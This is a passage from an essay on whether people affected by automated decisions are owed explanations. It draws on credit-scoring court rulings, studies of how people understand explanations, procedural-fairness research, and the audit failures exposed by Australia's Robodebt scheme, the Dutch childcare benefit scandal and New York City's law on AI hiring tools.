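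The Court of Justice of the European Union's reason for the right is that people can't properly contest an automated decision without understanding the reasons for it, which is close to Vredenburgh's idea of self-advocacy. The Court gives this reason in the subtitle of its press release on the case, *Automated credit assessment* (2025).

The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell someone how much a change in her data would have changed the result. Pamuk's criticism of such counterfactuals applies here, since CK could learn that an older applicant would have got the contract without learning why age should matter. A counterfactual also would not have explained why the assessment the agency sent her might differ from the real one. The Court ruled separately that the agency had to explain any such difference.

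This greatly weakens the claim to secrecy. If CK isn't entitled to the formula, protecting it is no reason to refuse her an explanation in plain words. A competitor would probably learn little from a letter telling one customer that her postcode and age had counted against her.

Sometimes even a plain explanation would reveal a trade secret or somebody else's data. The company must then give the allegedly secret information to the data protection authority or a court, which must weigh the interests on both sides case by case and decide how much the person may see. Austrian law had generally denied people access to their data when access would endanger a trade secret, but the Court of Justice of the European Union held that national law can't settle the matter in advance.

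This is better than the British procedure in that the judge must weigh the person's interest instead of asking only whether disclosure would do harm. But it is also weaker, because the Court insisted only that secrecy must not lead to a refusal of all information and set no minimum as definite as the gist. The Court also didn't say who would argue for CK while the judge read a file that CK couldn't see.

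The Vienna court had also asked whether a judge could use the secret material to check that the explanation was true. The answer mainly concerned how much CK could see. Still, a judge with the formula and CK's data could have an expert recalculate the score, which would catch an agency that sent customers one score and businesses another. A cryptographic proof could do part of this without revealing the formula to anyone. Either would be a valuable addition to a plain-language explanation, because a customer can understand an explanation without being able to tell whether it is true.

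### What happened in Austria afterwards

Twelve days after the ruling, Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), wrote to the trade association for credit agencies that it now expected explanations to meet a high standard. A general description of how scoring works would probably not be enough, and the explanation had to address the individual's case. An agency that claimed a trade secret might have to disclose it to the authority, and one that failed to explain or cooperate could be fined.

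In 2025 Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde, upheld a complaint against the credit bureau KSV1870 over an automated score. The privacy group noyb represented the complainant, who had also brought the case against an energy supplier. PPC Land's *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions* describes a case in which an agency denied making automated decisions at all. The court disagreed because other companies relied substantially on the agency's scores, which was much the same reason as in the SCHUFA case.

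Credit agencies have since had some success in court. In June 2026 Austria's Supreme Administrative Court (Verwaltungsgerichtshof) held that the economic statistics an agency uses in its scoring are not in themselves personal data, according to PPC Land's *Statistical credit score inputs fall outside GDPR, Austrian court rules* (2026). It set aside a lower court's finding that an agency had broken the law by withholding those statistics from a man who wanted to know how it had worked out his creditworthiness. On the same day the court annulled another judgment against an agency, in the case of a man who had first asked for his data in April 2021 (Verwaltungsgerichtshof, 2026).

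An agency may therefore be able to withhold its statistics without proving that they are a trade secret. This need not contradict the EU ruling, under which the logic of a decision covers the use of personal data "and other data". The agency could still have to explain what part the statistics played without disclosing them. But if courts let agencies leave the statistics out of the explanation too, someone refused credit because of average default rates in her district would learn only that the agency had her correct address.

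### Teachers' scores and a prison sentence

American courts have reached different results when a public body relied on a private company's secret formula. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v Houston Independent School District* (2017), the school district rated teachers with a system called EVAAS, which estimated each teacher's effect on students' test results, and it could dismiss those with low scores. The software company SAS owned the formula and kept it secret, so teachers couldn't check their scores. The district admitted that mistakes could occur, but it told teachers that it couldn't correct one score without paying to reanalyze the whole district, which might change everyone else's score.

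A federal judge in Texas ruled that the teachers could take their claim of unfair procedure to trial, but he didn't order SAS to disclose its formula. He said that if a public body makes important decisions about people's jobs with a secret algorithm that denies them a fair procedure, the right remedy is to overturn the policy and leave the trade secret alone. The district settled later that year and agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores they couldn't verify.

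The Wisconsin Supreme Court was more accepting of secrecy in *State v Loomis* (2016). Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to two offences connected with a drive-by shooting. Before sentencing, the judge received a report from COMPAS, a commercial tool that rated him as likely to reoffend. The tool's owner treated the weights given to different factors as a trade secret, and Loomis argued that he couldn't challenge the score without knowing them.

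The court rejected this. It said that Loomis could check the information about himself used for the score, such as his criminal record and his answers to the questionnaire. Judges could consider a score but not let it determine the sentence, and future reports had to carry warnings about the tool's limits, including its secrecy. The court also pointed out, correctly, that the sentencing judge had not seen anything that Loomis hadn't. That isn't very reassuring, because nobody in the Wisconsin courtroom knew how COMPAS had weighed Loomis's answers, whereas in the British cases a judge at least examined the evidence that the suspect couldn't see.

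The cases differ in ways that partly explain the results. Houston could dismiss a teacher because of her scores, whereas the Wisconsin judge had other reasons for his sentence. Loomis could also check his own record, but a teacher's score depended on calculations about thousands of students she had never met. Even so, it is hard to know how much weight a judge gives to the words "high risk", and Loomis couldn't argue that the tool had treated a fact about him unreasonably unless he knew how it had treated that fact.

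The cases also differ over who bears the consequences of secrecy. After the Houston ruling, a district that kept using secret scores risked losing the power to dismiss people with them, just as the British government loses a control order if it won't give the gist. In Wisconsin, the sentence stood without the company having to reveal its secret, so Loomis bore any risk of a mistake. The Houston ruling seems fairer, because the district chose to buy a system it couldn't explain and the teachers had no say in it.

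### A court that decides what she learns, and a court that learns it instead

Under the *Dun & Bradstreet* ruling, a judge reads the secret to decide how much CK should see. CK is still entitled to the explanation, and the judge's job is to stop the company withholding more of it than it needs to. In a British closed hearing without a gist, the judge also reads the secret, but decides the case on it and tells the suspect nothing of substance. The suspect has in effect lost his claim to an explanation and has to rely on someone trustworthy having heard one instead.

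If judges approve almost every request for secrecy, as the special advocates said they did, the person may get nothing even though a judge has formally considered what to give her. So the arrangement needs to set a minimum that the judge can't withhold from her.

How far a court can take the person's place depends on the reason for explaining. If the aim is to find mistakes, a judge with an expert may be better than CK at spotting a discrepancy between two scores, but would be worse than Ana at spotting a payslip entered twice. If the aim is self-advocacy, the court can withhold some things, such as the council's exact threshold, because Ana can challenge her income figures and plan her year without it. The court can't withhold the allegation itself, because then she would have nothing to answer.

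It is harder to respect the suspect by explaining the decision to a judge instead. Hoffmann treats the suspect's resentment as an unpleasant feeling that public safety can outweigh. On Darwall's account it is more than a feeling, because the suspect has the standing to answer an accusation and a closed hearing takes this away from him. But if there is a good reason for secrecy, such as protecting an informant's life, keeping quiet may not wrong him. De Kenessey's parent at the hospital also did nothing wrong, but still owed his colleague an explanation. A government in that position could at least tell the suspect that it is withholding something and, in general terms, why, then tell him the rest once the danger has passed. Similarly, the GDPR requires national laws that restrict the right to information to provide, where relevant, for telling people about the restriction, unless that would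 defeat its purpose.

Telling a court instead of the person is easiest to justify when the explanation is meant to secure public legitimacy, as in Lazar's example of an army that briefs the public's representatives in private. But even that purpose doesn't justify complete secrecy. The House of Lords refused to look at the closed evidence in AF's case, and Lord Hope explained that a final court of appeal's rulings must be open to everyone, including the person they concern.

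Whether secrecy justifies telling only a court also depends on whom the secret is meant to keep out. The government hides an informant's name from the suspect because the suspect may be dangerous, but a credit agency hides its formula from its competitors, and CK isn't one. She or her expert could read it after promising not to pass it on. When companies sue each other over stolen secrets, the EU's directive on trade secrets already lets a court restrict access to a small group, which must include at least one person from each side as well as their lawyers. It would be odd if a company accused of stealing a formula could send someone to read it, while a customer harmed by the formula could not.

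### Whether the gist is a principle or a compromise

The judges in AF's case disagreed about whether principle required the rule they were applying. Lord Hope thought it did, because the rule of law requires that a person know what others allege against him. Lord Brown called the European Court's solution "something of a compromise". He pointed out that a criminal conviction can't rest mainly on anonymous witnesses, whereas someone under a control order may never learn who accused him or exactly what they said.

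Both seem to be right, about different parts of the rule. The minimum follows from the purpose of the hearing, since a person can't answer a case she doesn't know. The judges treated this part as a principle. They held that if the government couldn't separate the allegation from its source, protecting the source didn't automatically take priority, and the order might have to be lifted. The line between allegations and evidence is the compromise. Sometimes a suspect could refute the evidence if he knew who had supplied it, for instance because the informant owed him money, and the gist of the allegations won't help him do that.

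How much the person should be told depends on what they need in order to reply. Lord Hope accepted that general allegations are not enough where details matter, and details nearly always matter in a benefit case. "Your circumstances appear to have changed" is a gist of sorts, but it is too vague for Ana to answer. A letter naming the month and the sum on her file would let her reply with a payslip.

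Even that letter would not help Ana challenge the scoring rule. The duty to give the gist comes from disputes about what one person did, and she could answer everything the council alleged about her without learning that the rule flags honest people with uneven pay as suspects. If the council had a good reason to hide the rule from claimants, a judge who gave her the gist would still have to find someone else to argue against the rule.

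## Whether affected people can use explanations, and what being told is worth to them

A letter naming the month and the sum on Ana's file helps her only if she reads it, understands it and can act on it. People who want the council to tell her tend to assume she can do all this, while those who would rely on auditors tend to assume she can't. Researchers have tested parts of both assumptions, but many participants were volunteers imagining a refusal, not people who had just lost their rent money. Psychologists have also studied whether people care how an organisation treats them when the treatment doesn't affect the result.

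### What people read into an explanation

Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, interviewed nine people about an AI system that scored applications for a higher credit card limit. The interviewees saw a chart of how much each factor had raised or lowered an applicant's score, a counterfactual, and a graph of how the score would move if one factor changed and the rest stayed the same. They generally understood what each one showed. But when they wanted to know something an explanation didn't show, they often made up a plausible answer without noticing that they were guessing. For example, they took the shape of the graph as evidence of how important a factor had been, which the graph can't establish. Seeing the right chart afterwards didn't reliably change their minds.

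Ana could easily make this kind of mistake. If the council told her that a jump in her income had raised her score, she might conclude that it thinks she earns too much, and turn down shifts.

Xuan and her colleagues then ran an online experiment with 316 people, most of whom knew little about AI or applying for credit. Everyone studied one kind of explanation for two sample applicants. Some had only the explanation and a short note about it. Others could also question a chatbot, which told them when the explanation couldn't answer their question. One version of the chatbot then showed them an explanation that could. Everyone then answered ten questions about two new applicants without the chatbot. The right answer to six of these was "cannot tell from this explanation", and people whose chatbot had shown them other explanations recognised this significantly more often than people who had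 no chatbot.

So people can learn the limits of an explanation if something points them out. But the chatbot users had to ask at least five questions about each sample applicant and spent about 16 minutes on the study, compared with 10 for those without one. A claimant who reads the council's letter between shifts is more like the second group.

Counterfactuals, which the EU's Court of Justice suggested might be enough for CK, don't seem especially easy to follow. In the loan study *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), people who received counterfactuals reported understanding their explanations less well than people who saw which factors had mattered. But the participants were assessing other people's loan applications, and someone who had been refused a loan might try harder to understand the explanation.

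A counterfactual can also mislead someone who understands it. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) discusses a loan applicant whose bank tells her that her account balance is too low. She will probably assume that any higher balance would do, and that small changes in her other circumstances won't matter. Both assumptions can be false if the bank uses a complex model. She might save more than the bank suggested, apply again and be refused again.

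### True reasons that lead to another refusal

A similar problem can arise even when a decision follows written rules, which ought to be easier to explain than a complex model. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) gives the example of a family applying for public housing in the United States. The family has assets above the $100,000 limit and owns a home it could live in, and either fact alone disqualifies it. A language model asked to explain the refusal mentioned only the asset limit, citing the correct regulation. Everything it wrote was true, but if the family brought its assets under the limit and reapplied, it would be refused again because of the home.

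Arunkumar V turned seven sets of rules into computer programs, including the American rules on food assistance, public housing and student aid, and had 20 language models explain refusals under them. In six of the seven sets, when a refusal had two or more reasons, correctly naming just one was almost never enough to show how the decision could be reversed. Between 92% and 99% of the most advanced models' explanations of such refusals mentioned facts that, if changed, could reverse the decision. Most of the stronger models and those allowed to reason at length still fell below 80% when there were four or more independent reasons. Many of the weaker models did better when told to list every rule that applied.

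The refusals were invented and nobody acted on the explanations, so the study can't show how often real claimants waste time this way. But a busy clerk could leave out the second reason as easily as a language model could, and in either case the council should list every reason for stopping a claim, not just the first one it finds.

Arunkumar V also asked language models whether the reasons in the explanations were correct, and the models passed nearly all of them. But a strong model found the bad explanations when asked whether acting on them would work. An auditor who checks the council's letters only for accuracy could likewise approve every one, while claimants discover the problem when the council refuses them again. The auditor could avoid this by following the advice in a sample of letters through to a new decision.

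Some people can't qualify even if they're told every reason they were refused. Under the three sets of American benefit rules, in between 45% and 86% of the possible refusals with several reasons, the applicant couldn't qualify by changing only things she could reasonably be expected to change. Those figures count every combination of circumstances equally, so they aren't shares of real applicants. An explanation might still save such a person from applying again, or let her see that the agency has a fact wrong.

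### Correcting a decision already made

Advice about what to change helps someone who wants a better result next time. Computer scientists call this recourse. Ana instead needs the council to correct a decision it has already made. They call this contestation, and Huang and Grote stress that it concerns a past decision. An explanation can be good for one purpose and poor for the other. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) argues that several common methods, including counterfactuals, are of limited value to someone contesting a decision.

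Suppose the council told Ana that she would have kept her benefit if she had earned £1,200 less in March. This describes the scoring model correctly, but it relies on the incorrect figure of £2,400 for her March earnings. Ana might notice that she actually earned £1,200 that month, or she might take the letter as advice to work less. A plain list of her wages would not suggest that she should work less.

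In an experiment reported in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kuehl, 2023), participants made decisions with the help of AI recommendations, and some saw which features the AI had relied on. These explanations didn't help them tell correct recommendations from incorrect ones. They did change how fair participants thought the AI was, and those views were related to how readily participants followed it.

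Those participants were judging strangers, whereas Ana can check her wages against a payslip. The result is therefore a better guide to how well she would assess the scoring rule than to how well she would spot an error in her wages. A study closer to her case would plant mistakes in people's own records, then compare those who received a letter listing the figures with those who were told only the decision.

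Finding the mistake may not be enough either. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) points out that a person can receive an explanation that satisfies the law and still be unable to verify or challenge it. She may have evidence but nowhere to take it, as when an online platform tells her exactly when it removed her post but offers no appeal. If people who receive explanations seldom get decisions reversed, the cause may be the lack of an appeal rather than the explanation.

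### Housing applicants and their helpers

In *Understanding Contestability on the Margins* (2024), Karusala, Upadhyay and colleagues studied how people deal with refusals. Around Boston, they interviewed six people who had applied for or received housing assistance, along with two case managers, three lawyers and four housing officials. Near Chennai, in southern India, they interviewed 20 villagers seeking title to land, as well as local officials and the staff of a charity helping the villagers. Neither case involved algorithms, but most of the difficulties would be the same if a computer had made the decisions.

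One Boston applicant was refused priority on the housing list, then won it on appeal with the help of a case manager. When interviewers asked whether she knew why the housing authority had refused her, she said, "I still don't understand actually why we were denied." The case manager had understood, and that was enough to correct the decision, even though the applicant never really understood the reasons herself.

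It is less clear that she could manage next time. She said she wouldn't appeal again, because she was an immigrant, was grateful to be in the country and didn't want to bother anybody. A better explanation might not have changed her mind, since she was worried about causing trouble rather than misunderstanding the decision.

Some applicants never received an explanation. The housing authority sent its letters by certified mail, which someone had to sign for, and applicants generally had ten days to answer. One official said few people replied to letters offering them a chance to respond before a refusal based on their criminal record, and wondered whether the letters had arrived. A woman who had checked on her application regularly for about ten years found on one visit that her name was no longer on the list, and the staff told her to reapply.

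People who do reply may not know which facts matter. One lawyer said tenants at risk of losing their housing assistance often just apologise and promise it won't happen again. He would instead tell the authority that his client was in treatment for anxiety and depression, and that her doctor would review her medication to prevent a repeat. Another lawyer said applicants often have a good legal argument without realising it. They might describe a disability but not ask for a "reasonable accommodation", the legal term for an adjustment to the rules. Officials aren't supposed to require those words, but may not help an applicant who doesn't use them.

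In India, several women said they were afraid to speak to officials because they had little schooling. The charity's coordinators, who came from the same communities, went with them. The coordinators also asked officials to sign and date a copy of each application, so that nobody could later claim it had never arrived. Some villagers who had gone alone had made several visits without learning anything about the proper procedure.

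The help these people received went beyond reading a file. In *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues interviewed 21 people about a city's system for detecting illegal holiday rentals. The interviewees similarly wanted help making sense of a decision and support in contesting it.

Representatives can struggle with automated systems too. Jin and Salehi interviewed 17 people who work in public defence in the United States, where the state provides lawyers for defendants who can't afford them. The interviews were about software that produces evidence for prosecutors, such as facial recognition and gunshot detection. The interviewees had trouble finding out how the software worked and how the authorities used it. They also had trouble getting expert help and persuading judges and jurors to question the software.

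### Who gains most from a right to explanation

A right that everybody holds may mainly benefit people with money, confidence and good advice. Although Vredenburgh defends a right to explanation in general, she argues that its effects in consumer credit may be objectionably unequal.

Suppose a bank refuses two people a loan because they owe too much on their credit cards, and sends them the same clear letter. One pays off a card from her savings and gets the loan a month later. The other understands the letter just as well but has no savings, so neither better wording nor an expert explaining the letter again would help him.

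Unequal ability to use explanations is seldom a good reason to keep the letter from the first applicant, because withholding it would not help the second. It is a better reason to spend more on help for people like the second, including Vredenburgh's free experts. The objection is stronger when people compete for something scarce. If a city has fifty vacant flats, an articulate applicant who wins an appeal may push a quieter one down the list. Ana isn't competing with other claimants, since correcting her file doesn't reduce their entitlements.

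Edwards and Veale's worry about burdening ordinary people is more serious if the burden falls unequally. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021), which analyses responses to a public consultation in Australia, notes that automated decisions, particularly by governments, often affect vulnerable people most. Even a successful challenge may not help anyone else. An Australian tribunal overturned automated welfare debts because of faults in the system itself, but the government kept using it.

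Organisations can also make explanations depend less on the recipient's resources. Harvard CRCS's *Contestability on the Margins*, a summary of Karusala and her colleagues' project, suggests asking applicants whether they want to be put in touch with a helper. A council could ask this on the claim form, so that a frightened claimant wouldn't have to find an adviser within ten days.

*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) suggests that an AI system that explains an agency's decisions could also tell people about deadlines, useful evidence and the steps in an appeal, which would mostly help those who can't afford a lawyer. It warns that the agency must not be able to turn these explanations into excuses designed to discourage appeals, although officials who write their own letters can do that too. An overseer could check for this by seeing whether appeals drop after the agency changes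 its standard letter, and whether the cases people stopped bringing had merit.

### Having a say when it is too late

A woman in Boston who was losing her housing voucher came to accept that she had no legal defence. She still wished that somebody had spoken up for her at the hearing, even if the result had been the same, because then she would have "left with my dignity and my self worth".

In 1990, the psychologists Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley published an experiment that tested whether people think a procedure is fairer when they can give their opinion, even if it cannot change the outcome. The experimenters set students a performance goal for a task. Some students could give their opinion before the goal was set, some only afterwards, when it was too late to make any difference, and some not at all. Those who spoke beforehand thought the procedure fairest, but those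 who spoke afterwards still thought it fairer than those who never spoke did. Feeling more in control accounted for only part of this effect.

The experiment is good evidence that people value being heard for reasons beyond getting what they want. It is weaker evidence about explanations, because speaking to someone isn't the same as receiving their reasons. But the researchers also varied how much the students were told, and relevant information also made the procedure seem fairer. Bies reports in *Beyond 'Voice'* that whether a decision-maker gives a justification influences people's judgements of fairness, separately from whether they had a chance to speak.

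People may value an opportunity even if they don't use it. In *Action or opportunity*, a laboratory experiment with 100 undergraduates, having the chance to speak predicted how fair they thought the procedure was, but actually speaking did not. If explanations work the same way, a council can't conclude from how few claimants ask for its reasons that the rest don't care, because they may be glad to know they could ask.

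Brockner and Wiesenfeld (1996), in *An integrative framework*, review evidence that people's satisfaction with a result depends more on whether the result seems fair than on how it was reached, while their opinion of the institution depends more on its procedures. If the council restored Ana's benefit without explanation, she might be happy with the money but think no better of the council.

### Experiments on automated decisions

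More recent experiments have applied these ideas to automated decisions. Yurrita Semperena, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, asked 267 people about loan decisions, varying whether the applicant received an explanation, whether a human oversaw the process, and whether the applicant could contest the result. Explanations and the chance to contest made the process seem fairer, but the researchers found no evidence that human oversight did. According to Karusala and her colleagues, though, the explanations didn't help people question how the process had been set up.

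*A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) describes another study, in which people considered decisions fairer if they came with clear reasons specific to the individual, whether a human or a machine had decided. People trusted the fairness of human decisions more, but giving reasons considerably narrowed the gap.

The loan experiment doesn't establish that people want reasons for themselves and aren't reassured when somebody else oversees the system. One study that finds no effect doesn't show that there is none, and a human who oversees a lender's decisions is not much like an independent auditor who can overturn them. None of these experiments compared a personal explanation with an assurance that an independent body had checked the decision, which is the comparison most relevant to Ana, since her council could offer her either.

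An experiment comparing explanations with independent review would not be hard to run. Researchers could pay people for a task, dock some of their pay by an automated rule, and make some of the deductions by mistake. One group would receive the reasons, another would learn that an independent examiner had checked their case and corrected any error, a third would get both, and a fourth neither. The experiment would show which groups felt fairly treated, and whether those who felt fairly treated had received the right pay.

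### Feeling fairly treated and being fairly treated

Almost all this research on fairness measures what people think is fair. Brockner and Wiesenfeld say they are concerned with perceptions of justice rather than any objective definition of it. The difference matters a lot if an organisation uses the findings to design its letters.

The students who spoke too late to change their goal still felt better about the procedure. A cynical council could get the same effect by inviting claimants to a friendly meeting after deciding their claims. Explanations can reassure people in the same way. In Schoeffer and colleagues' experiment, they affected how fair the AI seemed but didn't help anyone spot its mistakes. If the council tested two versions of its letter and kept the one that led to fewer appeals, it might choose the one that made errors harder to spot.

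People can also be content with bad treatment because they expect no better. The woman in Boston who didn't want to bother anybody might have called a wrongful refusal perfectly fair, but her saying so wouldn't have made it fair.

How much these findings matter morally depends on why the council has a duty to explain. If the reason is that explanations catch errors, or that they help people defend their interests and plan, evidence that they do neither would count heavily against telling Ana. But the evidence has to concern the relevant kind of explanation. A study in which people misread a graph of a credit model is weak evidence of whether they can recognise their own wages. Poor results may also be a reason to improve the explanation instead of dropping it, just as a hospital whose patients can't follow its consent form should rewrite the form before it considers operating without consent.

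Respect is a different kind of reason for explaining decisions, because it doesn't depend on explanations having useful effects. If Ana has the standing to demand an account from the council, she would still have it if the explanation upset her, for example by revealing that the council had suspected her of claiming money she wasn't entitled to. The popularity of explanations doesn't prove that organisations owe them either, since people can welcome things they aren't owed.

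The experiments make it harder to claim that people lose nothing by not being told, as long as the result is right. Anyone who would rather rely on auditors has to count that loss, but can still argue that it is small compared with the rent money a good audit would save. Karlan and Kugelberg could accept all these findings and reply that people like being told but are not owed an explanation.

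## Whether overseers find the errors that affected people would find

Ana would lose much less by not being told the council's reasons if an auditor caught every mistake she would have caught. We can roughly estimate how likely that is with simple arithmetic.

### Auditing a hundred claims

Suppose the council runs 10,000 claims through its scoring system and stops 400. It stops 100 of the 1,000 claims from people with irregular pay, or 10%, and 300 of the other 9,000, or 3.3%. People with irregular pay are three times as likely to lose their benefit. Ana couldn't learn this from her own file, however clear the council's letter was. An auditor with all the records could work it out in minutes, provided the council notes who has irregular pay. The gap alone wouldn't prove the rule unfair, because people with irregular pay may also make more mistakes in their claims.

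Suppose that 20 of the 400 stops, including Ana's, happened because somebody entered a month's pay twice. If the auditor picks 100 of the 10,000 claims at random, each of those 20 has a 99% chance of being left out of the sample. The chance that all 20 are left out is about 0.99²⁰, or 82%, so the audit has only about an 18% chance of including at least one. The sample also wouldn't be much use for studying irregular earners, because it would contain only about ten of them, and on average the council would have stopped the benefit of just one.

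An auditor worried about wrongful stops would do better to pick 100 of the 400 stopped claims. Each duplicate then has a one in four chance of being picked, and the chance that the sample includes at least one rises above 99%. But the auditor still has to recognise the mistake, and Ana's file looks normal. If the auditor noticed only one in ten of the duplicates in the sample, the chance of finding any would fall to about 40%.

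Ana would spot the mistake at once if the council told her the figure. Some claimants wouldn't report it, because they don't open official letters or are afraid to reply. But if half of the 20 claimants complained, they would reveal ten mistakes. An auditor who heard about even one of them could have a computer search all 10,000 files for repeated entries and probably find the rest. For this kind of mistake, one informed complaint may help an auditor more than checking a hundred random files.

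### What Robodebt's overseers knew

The arithmetic assumes that the council is honest with its auditor and corrects the errors the auditor finds. Australian officials did neither with Robodebt, the scheme that used averaged yearly income to accuse people of claiming too much welfare. Lawyers, a tribunal and an ombudsman examined it, but it still ran for more than four years.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes how the government calculated a person's average fortnightly income from tax records and compared it with what she had reported each fortnight. Somebody who earned $26,000 in the first half of the year and claimed benefits in the second would appear to have earned $1,000 every fortnight, including while she was on benefits, and to have hidden that half of her income. Unless she could prove otherwise, the government demanded money back,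 sometimes for periods as long ago as 2010.

Officials knew about the problem before the scheme began. The Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the report*, a guide to the later Royal Commission's findings, records that the Department of Human Services, which paid benefits, tested averaging in 2014. Just over 95% of the debts it produced differed from those staff calculated by hand. In the same year, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare law, advised that such debts might not be consistent with the legislation. The 2015 proposal to cabinet ministers mentioned neither the averaging nor the legal advice.

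By the end of 2016 people were complaining loudly about the debts, and in January 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the national government, opened an inquiry. Officials from Social Services met the Ombudsman's staff and didn't mention the 2014 advice. They then asked one of the lawyers who had written that advice to give a new opinion. She now said averaging was acceptable as a last resort, and the Royal Commission found that pressure from a colleague had influenced her.

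When the Ombudsman's office asked about the scheme's legal basis, Social Services first sent only the new opinion. Human Services had separately given the office a briefing that mentioned a need for new legislation, so the office asked again. This time Social Services sent both opinions, with the false explanation that the scheme had changed between them. In 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that a senior official had corruptly misled the Ombudsman, but it had too little admissible evidence to refer anyone for prosecution.

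The Ombudsman was deceived, but he had access to two conflicting opinions and could demand more documents. His office didn't get its own legal advice, and its April 2017 report didn't examine whether averaging was lawful. An appendix to the report contained a letter from the head of Social Services saying that the scheme met legal requirements. According to The Canberra Times' *Doubts over robodebt lawfulness should have been obvious to senior ACT public servant*, the Royal Commission found that the report gave the scheme a "veneer of legitimacy". Both departments kept citing the report to defend the scheme.

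In 2019 the next Ombudsman drafted a section on the scheme's legality for a follow-up report. The head of Human Services wrote to him that the legal position was "not uncertain", and he removed the section. Nineteen days after she wrote, the government's solicitors advised that someone challenging an averaged debt in court had a good chance of winning.

The tribunal that heard welfare appeals did much better. On 8 March 2017, a month before the Ombudsman's report, one of its members, the law professor Terry Carney, ruled that averaged income couldn't prove a debt. He told the department to recalculate the debt from actual fortnightly pay records, which it had the power to obtain. The department accepted the ruling for that person but kept averaging everyone else's income.

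The tribunal, an overseer, found exactly what was wrong with the robodebt scheme, but its ruling helped only one person. The tribunal didn't publish decisions at this level. An appeal would have made the case public, as The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* explains, but the department didn't appeal. The department also didn't tell other tribunal members about the ruling, and the Ombudsman seems not to have known of it. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports that the official who ran the department's internal reviews admitted she never read it.

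The government's other paid advisers had no more effect. The consultancy PricewaterhouseCoopers had almost finished a critical report in 2017 when the head of Human Services decided that her department shouldn't receive it, the Royal Commission found. In 2018 a law firm sent Social Services a draft opinion on whether averaging was lawful. The department paid the bill, never asked for a final version and didn't tell its minister. The privacy regulator carried out three narrow assessments of a type that gave it no power to compel documents.

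### How two claimants ended it

In February 2019 Madeleine Masterton asked the Federal Court to review her debt, and Deanna Amato brought a similar case in June. Both were clients of Victoria Legal Aid, a publicly funded legal service. Five days after Masterton filed her claim, the department recalculated her debt. The government tried in both cases to avoid a ruling on income averaging, but it now had to ask its best lawyers whether it would win. In September the Solicitor-General advised that averaging as the scheme used it did not comply with the law. Another barrister said there was no properly arguable defence to Amato's claim. In November the government conceded her case and stopped basing debts on averaged income alone. It later cancelled the debts and repaid the money.

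Overseers and government lawyers had already found the error several times, but they didn't publish it or couldn't make anyone act on it. The Ombudsman was also reluctant to confront the departments he investigated. An ombudsman has to work with the same departments year after year, whereas Masterton had no such relationship to protect. Her court case also required the government to defend its method with more than reassuring letters.

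Robodebt also shows how little most individuals could do alone. In a 2015 trial of the scheme, about 60% of people didn't respond when the department contacted them. Many of those who did respond would have known that they hadn't earned $1,000 in a fortnight when they had no work, but they had to prove it with years-old payslips. Few claimants could have told that averaging was unlawful as well as inaccurate, and Masterton and Amato needed lawyers to do so.

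The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) said that letting individuals ask for a review "could make no impression" on a failure of this size. Its recommendations include a body to audit automated decisions, publication of important tribunal rulings, and a legal duty on officials to assist the Ombudsman. It also recommended that government websites explain automated decisions in plain language, and that people have a clear way to get them reviewed. The recommendations for overseers would do more to prevent another Robodebt, while those for individuals would help people whose debts are wrong for reasons that no inquiry is investigating.

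### Childcare benefits in the Netherlands

The Dutch tax office wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as suspected fraudsters, mostly in the 2010s. It could demand a whole year's childcare benefit back because a signature was missing or a parent hadn't paid a small part of the cost. Parents knew they had used and paid for childcare, but the office often didn't say what proof it wanted. Some who asked for their files received pages that officials had largely blacked out.

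Here too, some overseers found the problem early. In 2017 the National Ombudsman reported on 232 families whose benefits the tax office had stopped, and said the office should compensate them. A legal adviser inside the tax office reached much the same conclusion that year, but her superiors didn't act on it. The Council of State, the highest court for such cases, kept upholding the demand for full repayment until October 2019. Its judges could check a parent's paperwork against the rule, but they mistakenly treated the rule as something the law required.

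Much of the pressure came from a lawyer, Eva González Pérez, who noticed that many parents using the same childminding agency had lost their benefits at the same time. Journalists and two members of parliament took up the case. A parliamentary inquiry reported in December 2020, and the government resigned the next month.

But neither the parents nor their lawyer could have learned from the letters about one of the worst faults. The tax office used a risk model that took account of whether an applicant was Dutch. The Dutch data protection authority established this in 2020 by investigating the tax office's systems, and found the practice discriminatory. A parent with a foreign passport might have suspected it, but her only evidence would have been her own case.

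### Audits that nobody can find

The Australian and Dutch overseers had to decide to investigate, whereas New York City's Local Law 144 makes checking routine. It requires independent annual bias audits of hiring tools and notices to candidates, and employers must publish a summary of the audit results. Enforcement began on 5 July 2023. About two months later, Fleischer-Black reported in *NYC AI Audit Law* that searches and tips from lawyers and auditors had turned up published results from only five companies.

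For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers, as a job applicant would, for the audit reports and notices required by New York City's Local Law 144 on automated hiring tools. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The other 373 employers may still have complied, because the law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. An outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer uses no such tool, thinks the law doesn't cover its tool, or is ignoring the law.

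New York City's consumer and worker protection department enforces Local Law 144, the city's law on AI in hiring. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025. According to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), the department had examined 32 companies and found one case of possible non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff found 17 among the same companies. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how the department handled complaints.

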